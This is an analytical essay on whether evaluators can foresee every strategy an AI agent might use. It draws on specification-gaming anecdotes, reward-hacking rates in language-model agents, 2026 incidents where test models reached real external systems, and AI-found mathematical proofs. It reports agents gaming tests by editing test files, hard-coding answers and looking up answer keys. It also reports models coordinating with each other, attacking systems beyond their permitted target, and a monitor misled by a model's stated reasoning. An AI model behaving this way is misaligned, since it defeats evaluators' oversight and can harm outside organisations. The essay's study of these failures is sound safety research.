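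The bugs also complicate the claim that a simulation limits an agent to interactions the experimenter wrote in, because experimenters write some in by mistake. Karl Sims, who evolved simulated creatures in the early 1990s, found that some of them swam at impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. The twitching made errors in the simulator's arithmetic add up to free energy. So a simulation does confine an agent to what is in the code, but its author may not know everything in the code. The author can at least read the code and fix the mistakes, as Sims did, which nobody can do for a laboratory full of electronics.

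### How much weight the anecdotes can bear

The elbow-walking robot sounds almost obvious once explained. Lehman and colleagues warn readers about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. They ask readers to allow for this bias and to trust the experimenters' reports of surprise.

A report that a strategy surprised an experimenter doesn't establish that they failed to list it. They may have never thought of it, thought of it but considered it unlikely, or believed it was impossible. Only the first is a failure to list, and someone who wrote nothing down beforehand may not remember which it was. Some of the anecdotes involve no surprising strategy. For example, Lehman and colleagues count it as a surprise that a university art show, which accepted 35.5% of submissions, accepted a set of evolved images and gave it an award.

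The details of anecdotes also tend to change in retelling. The collection repeats the story that Thompson's circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory, but omits that it worked perfectly over a 10°C range. Most of the other accounts come directly from the researchers involved, which makes them more reliable than the stories that used to circulate by word of mouth.

A bigger problem is that nobody counted the runs that went as expected. Ninety surprises in 1,000 experiments would be a much higher rate than ninety in a million. The call asked for surprising cases, and the organisers then chose the best of them. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in the field from the number and variety of examples they found. They may be right, but a collection made this way can't show it. There were probably many more surprises than the 90 submitted, since researchers usually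 fix a bug and publish only the final experiment. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers to find out how often surprises occur. Layzell's oscillator experiment is unusual in having a count of successes, with half of its runs producing what he had asked for.

The anecdotes do show that capable people who had written the fitness function, and often the simulator, repeatedly missed strategies that a simple search then found. Sometimes many other people had missed them too, so human failure to find a strategy was poor evidence that none existed. An evolutionary algorithm playing the arcade game Q\*bert learned to finish the first level without moving on to the next, while still gaining points. This raised the record score for a program from about 24,000 to nearly a million. People had been playing the game for decades, and even its original developers, who had worked on a different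 version, didn't know about the bug.

Experience helps researchers anticipate kinds of strategy more than specific strategies. Sims came to assume that evolving creatures would exploit any energy leak in a simulator, but he couldn't infer from this where the leaks were. Lehman and colleagues say that experienced researchers develop better intuitions, but that a new simulation still sometimes surprises them. They advise looking for loopholes as an adversary would and watching what the evolved designs do instead of relying on the scores. Trained AI systems can exploit flawed objectives in similar ways, which AI researchers call specification gaming.

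In each of these cases, the agent was far less intelligent than the people it surprised. Thompson's algorithm had no concept of a circuit, and Layzell's had no concept of a radio. The agents had the advantage of trying a huge number of designs without an engineer's habits, and in the hardware experiments they were scored on physical hardware. The cases are therefore good evidence that an unfamiliar kind of search can produce strategies missing from an expert's list, but not that greater intelligence does so.

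A very intelligent agent could also run an evolutionary algorithm, so it would have at least these strategies available wherever it could make many trials and get a quick, reliable score for each. Thompson's search needed about 250,000 tests on a physical chip, and almost all of them failed. An agent that had to succeed on its first attempt, or keep its earlier attempts unnoticed, couldn't search like that in the real world. It would have to search in a simulation, and neither Thompson's tone detector nor Layzell's 25 kHz oscillators worked when researchers simulated them.

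## AI systems that exploit flaws in their tasks

Many trained AI systems have exploited flaws in their tasks, like the evolved "jumpers" that scored well by falling over. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. People do this too, such as when a student rewarded for good homework copies someone else's.

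In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm wasn't touching the block. The arm learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and training makes it more likely to repeat those that earned more reward.

Suppose each block is a 3 cm cube. If the arm stacks the red block on the blue one, the red block's bottom face ends up 3 cm above the table. If the arm turns the red block upside down where it lies, that face ends up at the same height. Both results earn the same reward, but stacking requires a careful grip, a lift and an accurate release. The real arm learned to flip the block. An arm that starts out moving more or less at random is likely to flip the block by chance before it manages to stack it, and training then reinforces the flip.

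The designers could add a rule that the block's top face must be above its bottom face. The arm might then rest the block on some other object 3 cm tall, so they would also need a rule that the bottom face lines up with the top of the blue block. Each rule excludes some wrong solutions, but only if someone thinks of it.

### The boat race and the list of examples

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing computer game. OpenAI wanted the agent to finish the race quickly, but it earned points for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to go in circles and hit the same blocks over and over.

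Rewards for progress towards a goal are called shaping rewards, and designers can make them safe. They give each position *s* a value Φ(s), such as the distance covered along the course. When the agent moves from *s* to *s′*, they pay it

Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

A boat that goes in a circle ends where it began, so its gains and losses from changes in position cancel, ignoring a small adjustment for delayed rewards. The green blocks, however, gave points on every lap. If, hypothetically, one lap took ten seconds and earned 30 points, ten minutes of circling would earn 1,800 points, while a boat that finished the course would pass each block only once.

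The boat race exposed a known kind of loophole. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a simulated bicycle that rode in circles because it earned reward for moving towards its goal and lost none for moving away. A year later, researchers published a remedy, the mathematical result about safe shaping rewards. OpenAI's agent found the same kind of loophole 17 years after that.

By April 2020 Krakovna and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, had collected about 60 examples of specification gaming from existing lists and other researchers' contributions. Like the anecdotes about digital evolution, these were notable cases with no count of the uneventful ones. The essay that introduced the list is useful here for another reason, which is that it describes several kinds of flaw and so provides a dated list to compare with later cases:

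- A shaping reward pays for something other than finishing, as in the boat race.
- The measure of success leaves out a requirement, as with the Lego blocks.
- A human judge can't see properly. One simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that it seemed to be grasping it.
- The simulator has a bug. One simulated robot hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking.
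- The designer wrongly assumes that the surrounding software has no bugs or security holes.
- The agent can tamper with the objective itself, for example by taking over the computer that stores its reward.

Krakovna and colleagues described the last two kinds of exploit without a real case to work from, illustrating them only with imaginary systems, such as one that directs traffic. Their descriptions count against any version of uncontainability in which people can recognise such exploits only afterwards.

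### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, published in 2019, is unusual because the order of the discoveries is known. Two teams of simulated agents played in an area with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders gained a point at each moment when all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' rewards were the reverse. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and the seekers had to wait at the start while the hiders prepared. Over hundreds of millions of games, the teams went through six stages:

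1. The hiders ran away and the seekers chased them.
2. The hiders built shelters out of boxes.
3. The seekers used ramps to climb over the walls.
4. The hiders locked the ramps in place, or took them inside, before the seekers could move.
5. The seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then rode the box to the shelter.
6. The hiders locked the boxes as well.

OpenAI listed the fifth strategy, box surfing, as a surprising behaviour. It worked because an agent moved by applying a force to itself, even when it wasn't on the floor. An agent standing on a box could therefore hold on to it and drag it along. The team had written this movement rule, so it had the fact needed to predict box surfing but hadn't noticed the consequence.

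The list also included exploits of the physics simulator. Some hiders removed the ramps by pushing them through the walls of the playing area, and some seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Karl Sims's swimming creatures used the same class of trick some 25 years earlier. Box surfing is harder to classify because riding on furniture was new, but an experienced researcher might well have listed "uses a quirk of the simulated physics" in advance.

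### How often current agents cheat

Current language-model agents write programs, run commands and search the internet, so they have far more ways to exploit a task than an AI steering a boat in a game. Researchers usually call such exploitation reward hacking or cheating, and several groups now measure how often it happens.

METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, spent three weeks examining OpenAI's o3 before its release in 2025. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR found reward hacking in about 1–2% of test cases.

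Later that year, METR (2025) released MALT, a collection of 10,919 records of agents working on software and research tasks. In 103 of these runs, a model tried to bypass or ignore a task's constraints without being prompted to. One agent was supposed to speed up a script that trained a model, but it skipped the training and submitted a link to the reference model, which guaranteed a matching result. Another agent was told not to train on hand-written answers and wrote some anyway.

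The 103 confirmed cases of unprompted reward hacking are just under 1% of the 10,919 runs, but METR warns that the frequency of its labels does not meaningfully measure how common the behaviour is. It found the cheating partly by looking for odd scores and for words such as "hack" and "exploit". Nobody had thoroughly checked 8,229 of the runs it presumed benign, and METR expected about 6% of those labels to be wrong. That would be about 490 runs, nearly five times the number of confirmed cases.

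In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a reward-hacking test with 25 scenarios. Reward-hacking rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%.

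Gray Swan, as quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, says the target cheating rate should be very close to 0%, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent that met 100 such opportunities would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once, assuming each was independent.

These percentages depend heavily on the test. Opus 5.5 never tried to cheat in the CheatBench chess and Go games described in the first section, but Gray Swan found a rate of 4.1%, and IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* gives the model's overall CheatBench rate as 11%. That was the lowest overall rate on CheatBench, and the next lowest was 39%.

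More capable models don't reliably cheat more often. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden sequence of characters by hacking a permitted target. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, but the rate showed no clear trend with capability. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also found mixed results on frequency, but it found that the methods had become more sophisticated. This fits Krakovna and colleagues' earlier argument that a better learning algorithm might find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss.

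### What a cheating rate leaves out

Suppose one model cheats on 628 of 1,000 tasks (62.8%), always by editing the same test file, and another cheats on only eight (0.8%), but in eight ways that nobody has ever described. The second model would be much stronger evidence for cognitive uncontainability, because evaluators could stop the first with one well-known precaution.

The published percentages don't separate familiar methods from unfamiliar ones, so they don't show whether the real models with those two rates are like this. They also measure how often a model cheats, whereas uncontainability concerns the methods it could find. Training that makes a model less inclined to cheat will lower its rate even if it can still find every method it could before.

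Evaluators can only count the cheating they detect. AISI checked its automated monitor against examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, and describes its figures as a lower bound. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its figures may omit cases its current tool did not detect. Such tools are probably best at catching the kinds of cheating that people already recognise, so they are most likely to miss the unfamiliar kinds, which matter most for this question.

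### New classes or new instances?

Published exploit rates can't confirm that most exploits are new instances of known classes, because several benchmarks contain only shortcuts that their designers thought of first. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks with built-in opportunities to skip checks, infer answers from nearby information or tamper with the functions that evaluate their work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) made it easy for programming agents to edit the test files, or to "hard-code" the tests by storing the expected answers instead of computing them. Such benchmarks measure well how often agents take known shortcuts, but the exploits they count will mostly be of known kinds.

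METR's work on MALT came closer to testing the evaluators' list. METR started with labels based on earlier cases and on brainstorming about how a model might deliberately underperform. While going through the records, it found other behaviour, including hard-coded answers, brute-force solutions and signs that a model knew it was being tested, and added new labels for a miscellaneous group. This group contained 34 of the unprompted examples and the other groups contained 150, so the original labels missed nearly a fifth. But recognising a test is not a way of cheating, and although hard-coding was new to METR's list, programmers have known for decades that a program can pass its tests that way.

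As another rough check, the table compares the kinds of flaw in the 2020 essay with eight exploits from 2025 and 2026. Two come from Rogero's survey. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark its questions came from and then looked for the answer key online, succeeding twice and failing 16 times. In the other, OpenAI models used an internal software system to message each other and coordinate.

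| Exploit | Closest kind in the 2020 essay | Precaution it would have suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting a link to the reference model (METR) | Measure leaves out a requirement | None in particular |
| Storing the expected test answers (Gabor and colleagues) | Measure leaves out a requirement | None in particular |
| Editing the test files (Gabor and colleagues) | Tampering with the objective | Lock the files |
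| Faking a 3D rendering with an image generator (IT Brew) | Judge can't see properly | Ask for the 3D model itself |
| Searching the internet for the solution (AISI) | The student who copies homework | Block the internet |
| Attacking a computer that isn't the target (AISI) | Overlooked security holes | Isolate and secure the system |
| Identifying the benchmark, then finding its answers (Rogero) | The student who copies homework | Block the internet |
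| Coordinating through a shared system (Rogero) | None | None |

Sorted this way, seven of the eight exploits belong to a kind that the essay described, though it described two of them only through a comparison with a student. Someone else might sort a few differently, and hindsight makes the matching easier. The eight are also well-known cases, not a random sample. Still, the result fits the suspicion that new kinds are fairly rare.

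One objection is that a broad enough class covers anything. "Satisfies the specification without achieving the intended outcome" covers all eight exploits, but it is only the definition of specification gaming. If an exploit must closely match one of the essay's actual examples, only the faked rendering counts, because it resembles the hand in front of the camera. Coverage of the same eight exploits is therefore 100%, 88% or 13%, depending on how broad the classes are.

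The third column offers a way to choose between these figures. A class is narrow enough to be useful if knowing about it would lead an evaluator to take a precaution that stops the new case. By this standard, five of the eight exploits belonged to classes that had been usefully described. "The measure leaves out a requirement" is true of the linked model and the stored answers, but it doesn't specify which requirement is missing, so an evaluator who knew that class could still have missed instances of it.

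Even five is a generous count. Blocking the internet would stop an agent from looking up answers, but evaluators can't do that when the test measures how well the agent uses the internet, as Opus 4.6's did. Withholding the benchmark's name would have failed because the model worked out which benchmark it was.

Coordination is the best candidate for a new class, since every example and imagined system in the essay involves a single agent. But other writers had discussed collusion between AI systems for years, so it was new only to this list. An evaluator's list can omit a strategy that someone else has already described.

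### The 2026 test incidents

An evaluator can also miss strategies by being wrong about the agent's environment. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Each model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target. It was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the real internet.

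The evaluators misjudged the boundary of the domain, because they thought the system was confined to a simulation when it could act on the real world. They could have listed every strategy available inside a sealed simulation, and the list would not have included harming a real company. This differs from the case of the evolved radio, where the problem was what a simulation leaves out.

The models made mistakes of their own in addition to the evaluators' mistakes. Anthropic first thought that the models attacked real systems because they believed those systems were simulated. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. One model correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed without checking that the company was part of the exercise. Another eventually realised that its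 surroundings were real and stopped, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from earlier points.

People had foreseen this kind of action. Krakovna and colleagues warned in 2020 about unnoticed security holes, and pointed out that an assumption that is safe for an agent in a sealed simulator fails for one acting in the real world. Anthropic had reported milder forms of both the biased reasoning and the recklessness in earlier models, and it doesn't consider the incidents a new kind of misalignment. The evaluators had also chosen the right precaution, cutting the models off from the internet. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if that isolation had worked.

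Evaluators had not foreseen the particular circumstances as well. Anthropic's tests before release had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted area. Anthropic has since added one, and thinks other gaps probably remain. In a similar case at AISI, an accidental misconfiguration had made a test impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

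Anthropic also wrote that the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences of these known failures could be. Although this kind of behaviour was already on the list, Anthropic had failed to bound its consequences.

An automated evaluator also failed to recognise harmful actions when Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the records of the most serious incident. With access to the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as simulated, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Without it, the monitor flagged about half. The monitor had treated the actions as harmless on the basis of the model's stated reasons, not because it lacked technical knowledge, as the medieval householder did with the air conditioner.

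Anthropic reviewed that model's training and sorted the episodes it had flagged for biased reasoning by the excuse involved. The most common excuse, at 42.1%, was that the tests wouldn't check something. The excuse behind the worst incident, that the situation wasn't real, made up 0.5%, so ranking the excuses by frequency would have put it near the bottom.

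## AI solutions to open mathematical problems

Mathematicians usually expect a statement they call a conjecture to be true, and they say so in print. If an AI model later refutes it, there is a dated record of what experts had expected. Few of the surprises in games, circuits or flawed tests have such a record.

Mathematics is useful evidence for two other reasons. First, its rules are fully stated, because nearly all of it follows from a short list of axioms. An unknown regularity in mathematics is a consequence of those axioms that nobody has derived, so finding one takes no experiment. Second, mathematicians can check a solution line by line or have a computer do it. Lean, a widely used proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

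Here the agent is an AI model, the evaluators are mathematicians, and a strategy is a proof or counterexample that settles a question. A conjecture shows which answer experts expected, but not which methods they had considered. The best evidence about the methods is what mathematicians said after seeing the solution.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, a point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1, which makes about 2*n* pairs in all. A longer distance does better. Twelve grid points lie exactly 5 units from a given point, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those into unit distances, for about 6*n* pairs. By choosing distances that arise in more and more ways, Erdős reached

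n^(1 + c/log log n)

where *c* is a positive constant. The exponent sinks slowly towards 1 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that it must do so in every arrangement.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1 + ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed positive number. Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, give a simplified proof followed by comments from each of the nine mathematicians. In their worked example, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. The extra factor n^ε doesn't reach 2 until *n* has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits, but the conjecture covered every *n*, however large.

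The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model used larger number systems in much the same way:

1. Take a number system in which each number has many coordinates, each of them a point in the plane.
2. Find many numbers whose coordinates all lie exactly 1 unit from the origin.
3. Collect numbers whose coordinates all stay within a fixed distance of the origin. Many pairs of them will differ by one of the numbers from step 2.
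4. Keep only one coordinate of each number. The pairs from step 3 are still exactly one unit apart.

The hard part is finding enough numbers in step 2. The model found them using an infinite sequence of number systems with more and more coordinates. Mathematicians have known how to build such sequences since the 1960s.

Most of the tools were therefore old. Others had already used such sequences to construct codes and pack spheres. Alon and colleagues write that letting the number of coordinates grow without limit was new to this problem. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, called the argument a very "human" but extremely ingenious proof.

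Their accounts of why people missed it differ. Timothy Gowers had thought a little about the problem, but it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. Jacob Tsimerman did look for a counterexample and thought of increasing the number of coordinates, but he found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. He had the main idea and set it aside, like the grandmasters who wrote down AlphaZero's move and then chose another. Will Sawin explains that the route looked unpromising because replacing Erdős's numbers with any single larger system gives essentially the same bound, so nothing suggests trying a whole sequence of them.

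Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that a similar group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had been assembled to look for one a month earlier. If so, people missed the strategy because nobody had given it enough attention, not because they were incapable of finding it. But she made this judgment after seeing the answer, and Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a finished proof obvious.

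Gowers offers a rough way to measure how far an expert was from a solution. Suppose the expert needs *k* bits of hints and then time *t* to complete the proof. The difficulty is about

2^k + t

because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possible sequences of them. For the unit distance problem, he suggests that the first hint is to look for a counterexample and the second is to generalise the best known construction. Sawin supplied a third, about using number systems of increasing size. The first two are so generic that they could go on a list for almost any problem. If all the hints came to ten bits, there would be 1,024 sequences to try. That is hopeless for people who need weeks for each one, but it may be quite manageable for a machine.

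### The Jacobian conjecture

The second result concerns polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers and compute another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. Some of these maps give different outputs for any two different inputs that are close enough together. The Jacobian conjecture implies that these maps also give different outputs for inputs that are far apart. The formal conjecture is that if a map's Jacobian determinant (a measure of how it stretches volume near each point) is a non-zero constant, the map has a polynomial inverse.

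On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions. He had found it using Claude Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*. The map sends (x, y, z) to these three numbers:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone can check by hand that (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). A slightly longer calculation shows that the Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the counterexample in the proof checker Isabelle, in an entry dated the day of the announcement.

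Finding the map was much harder. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the mathematician's blog What's new, notes that the map has degree seven, so its determinant could have degree as high as 18. This means 1,329 coefficients must vanish, while each of the map's three polynomials has only 120 to adjust. He concludes that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find the map.

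Tao then explains most of the surprise. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. But if the two polynomials in a pair share no root, slightly different pairs give different products. Multiplication therefore gives different outputs for nearby inputs but the same output for some distant ones, as a counterexample must. It remains to reduce the problem to three dimensions. One such reduction happens to produce a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and Tao has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for that.

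His post went up the day after the announcement, the same day Fortune (2026) described AI as "reaching places where the human mind can't follow". In this case, people worked out an explanation of the map fairly quickly, using standard algebra. Their explanation is a reconstruction, so it doesn't show how the model found the map.

It is less clear what experts expected here than for unit distances. Tao calls the conjecture notorious but doesn't say how many people believed it. The result is therefore better evidence about the difference between finding a solution and checking it than about a confident forecast that failed.

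### The matrix multiplication exponent

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the standard way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about n³ multiplications. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), Volker Strassen set out in 1969 to prove that multiplying two-by-two matrices takes eight multiplications and discovered that seven are enough. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and later improvements brought it to about 2.37. The exponent can't go below 2, because the answer contains n² numbers, and IFLScience reported that most experts expected it to reach 2 eventually.

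In October 2026 OpenAI published a model's proof that matrix multiplication algorithms can have exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4, or 2.25. On 24 November it published a proof that no algorithm can have an exponent below 9/4. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns takes about a billion operations at that exponent, compared with a hundred million at an exponent of 2 and a trillion with the schoolbook method.

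Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was less surprised by the number, 9/4, than by the prospect of proving any exponent above 2. The proof uses an apparently unrelated problem, checking whether a list contains repeated items. It starts with a circuit that sorts a list and compares neighbouring items. If matrix multiplication had an exponent below 9/4, one could compress many such circuits into a single circuit too small to do their combined job.

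Experts were wrong about the answer, but they had correctly proved that the exponent is no lower than 2. For unit distances, mathematicians proved in 1984 that the number of pairs can't grow faster than n^(4/3), and that bound also still stands. The limits that failed had been believed but not proved. In late October, another result from an OpenAI model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that certain problems are too hard to solve quickly. Hundreds of papers had relied on it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. An evaluator who wants to bound an agent's success should therefore treat a widely believed limit very differently from a proved one.

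The new lower bound is a proved limit, like the one for checkers. No agent, however intelligent, can use ordinary arithmetic to multiply matrices exactly with an exponent below this bound.

### Four thousand problems

These results are famous partly because they were surprising, so they can't show how often AI solutions surprise experts. For OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, we at least know roughly how many problems the model was given. The company gave one internal model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and published 722 manuscripts grouped into 372 families, according to *New Math from OpenAI* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Each solution took about three hours of computing on average. If each family counts as one problem, the model solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems.

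Earlier announcements included no such figure. When OpenAI released ten results in August, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success, but he didn't say how many. Mowshowitz quotes the remark in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

The 9% measures how often the model succeeded, not how often its solutions surprised mathematicians. A proof of something everyone believed, by a method everyone had considered, would count among the 372. Some of the answers were what specialists had hoped for. For example, the model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent years trying to prove. The roughly 3,600 failures also don't show that mathematicians had thought of every workable approach to those problems, since the model may have missed one.

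The ideal record would be a list of plausible approaches to each problem, written by experts before the release. The nearest substitute is sorting the ideas afterwards. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 of the 372 families and tried to separate new arguments from established tools and new combinations of those tools. Xie calls the judgements of novelty provisional and sometimes mixed, and 38 families are too few to establish the proportion of new arguments in the whole release.

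*Beyond Correctness* (2026) argues that mathematics has no systematic method for deciding whether a correct proof is new. One could check whether a theorem is missing from Lean's main library, but that test counts trivial unrecorded theorems and results published elsewhere as new.

The verdict can also depend on which expert one asks, because a strategy missing from one specialist's list can already be in print. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that one of the August proofs extended his own work with techniques "probably known, in some collective fashion" to specialists in other fields. Scientific American reports that another August proof, about packing balls in high-dimensional space, depended on an argument from a 2016 paper by the mathematician Miller and a collaborator.

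Experts mostly describe the proofs they have understood as new combinations of known ideas, which suggests that a broader panel of evaluators would have anticipated more of them. But the long proofs that nobody has yet understood may contain a larger share of unfamiliar ideas, so this sample is probably biased towards the familiar.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

An evaluator can also overlook something ordinary. Some widely used American cryptography standards depend on "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000, and some people suspected a backdoor. An NSA employee had recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, so people searched for it.

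In 2023 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty to anyone who could find it. But the employee may have misremembered, and the seeds may have come from an ordinary random number generator.

Most programmers would think of that possibility early if asked where random-looking numbers come from. If an AI model showed that it was right, people would probably have missed it because they followed a piece of testimony that pointed elsewhere. An AI's success where people failed is therefore not always evidence of an exotic strategy.

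### Finding, checking and understanding a solution

The unit distance result supports a weak version of ordinary cognitive uncontainability, in which capable experts with decades to think may fail to list a winning strategy. If Wood is right, the experts in this case could have listed the strategy but did not.

The strong form of uncontainability fails for any complete formal proof where a proof checker exists, because an evaluator can recognise a correct proof by running the checker. A proof contains every reason why it works, whereas the blueprint of an air conditioner wouldn't have convinced the medieval householder because it leaves out the physics. The same mathematicians might still have rejected a one-line summary of the idea that worked. Tsimerman had thought of roughly what that summary would say and didn't pursue it.

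A checker also protects people from accepting strategies that fail. Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one. OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts, and Mowshowitz notes that they came from the group without Lean proofs.

Someone can confirm a proof in this way and understand very little of it. The clearest example is in the matrix multiplication paper. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed an important theorem among its intermediate steps. It shows that any circuit that checks *n* items for repeats needs at least

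n(log n)^a

logic gates, for some positive constant *a*. This grows faster than the list itself. Researchers had been looking for a bound of this kind on general circuits since the early 1970s. OpenAI hadn't announced it, and Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone there had noticed. He thinks it may matter more than the result about matrices, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026).

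Running Lean can establish that a theorem is true, but it doesn't give an evaluator a list of what else the same ideas make possible. The Lean proof may also cover less than the paper. For the matrix bound, it covers only circuits without division, while the manuscript allows division, as Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* points out. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) recommends recording separately which arguments people have reconstructed and which results they have accepted from earlier papers.

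AI proofs are understood less often than they are checked. In a post collected by Planet Musings (2026), the physicist Matt Strassler calls most of the October papers long, technical and extremely difficult to read, and says the world has too few experts to verify and condense them all. An anonymous early-career mathematician in the same collection is more hopeful about explanations and reports that GPT does a phenomenal job of going through a proof step by step. The unit distance proof also supports some optimism. People shortened it to a few pages within weeks, and simplified one step by using a single prime number where the model had used many.

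Proof checkers do not test for understanding. The early-career mathematician in Planet Musings suggests ending the journal system and giving people credit for presenting lemmas to each other at workshops. A talk is a weak test of understanding because a speaker can rehearse an explanation, but the audience can at least ask questions.

Few practical domains have even a checker. To build one, people must state the goal exactly and write down every rule that matters, which nobody can do for a negotiation or a business plan. Programmers come closest, because they can sometimes prove that software meets a written specification. But the specification may omit something they wanted, as the reward for the height of the red Lego block did. Engineers can use simulators, though these rejected Thompson's and Layzell's working circuits, and doctors rely on clinical trials, which test a treatment by giving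 it to people.

Even in mathematics, the checker verifies only the finished proof. Arbital's imaginary provability oracle was sealed in a box, but a model that writes long papers on a networked computer has many more options. If the model broke into another machine for extra computing time and then produced a correct proof, Lean would accept it.

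## Whether the claim can be proved wrong

One working strategy that isn't on the list would refute the claim "This list contains every strategy that works." Successes with listed strategies can't prove the claim, however many there are, because it covers every possible strategy. A single map refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which was likewise a statement about every map of a certain kind. Checking a million maps that obeyed the conjecture would not have proved it.

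One example would confirm the claim "Some strategy that works is missing from your list", but failed searches can't refute it, since the missing strategy may be somewhere nobody has looked. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a theory belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would conflict with it. A statement that something exists, with no limit on where, fails this test because nobody can search the whole world.

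One of Popper's later examples is about a strategy. It is the claim that some Latin formula cures every disease when spoken in the proper ritual manner. Nobody can refute this, because nobody can try every formula in every manner, yet hardly anyone believes it.

In a small domain, the claim can be proved wrong. A computer can search all of tic-tac-toe and show that no list is missing a strategy that wins against a perfect player, because none exists. But uncontainability is mostly a claim about rich domains, which nobody can search completely. Failed searches there make a missing strategy less likely but can't rule one out.

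### Adding enough detail to be wrong

To be refutable, the claim has to specify the agent, the domain and how often the agent will use an unlisted strategy. For example, it could predict that when a particular agent succeeds at a particular kind of task, at least 10% of its successes will use a strategy that belongs to none of the classes on a given list. Both sides could then agree that fewer than five such successes in the next 100 would count as a refutation. If the true rate were 10%, a result that low would occur only 2.4% of the time. They need to agree on a threshold because, as Popper recognised, no result strictly contradicts a statement about probability.

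If an agent used an unlisted strategy in 10% of its successes, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing none in 20 successes, so seeing none in a sample that small proves little. If the rate were 1%, it would take about 300 successes for the chance of seeing none to fall below 5%.

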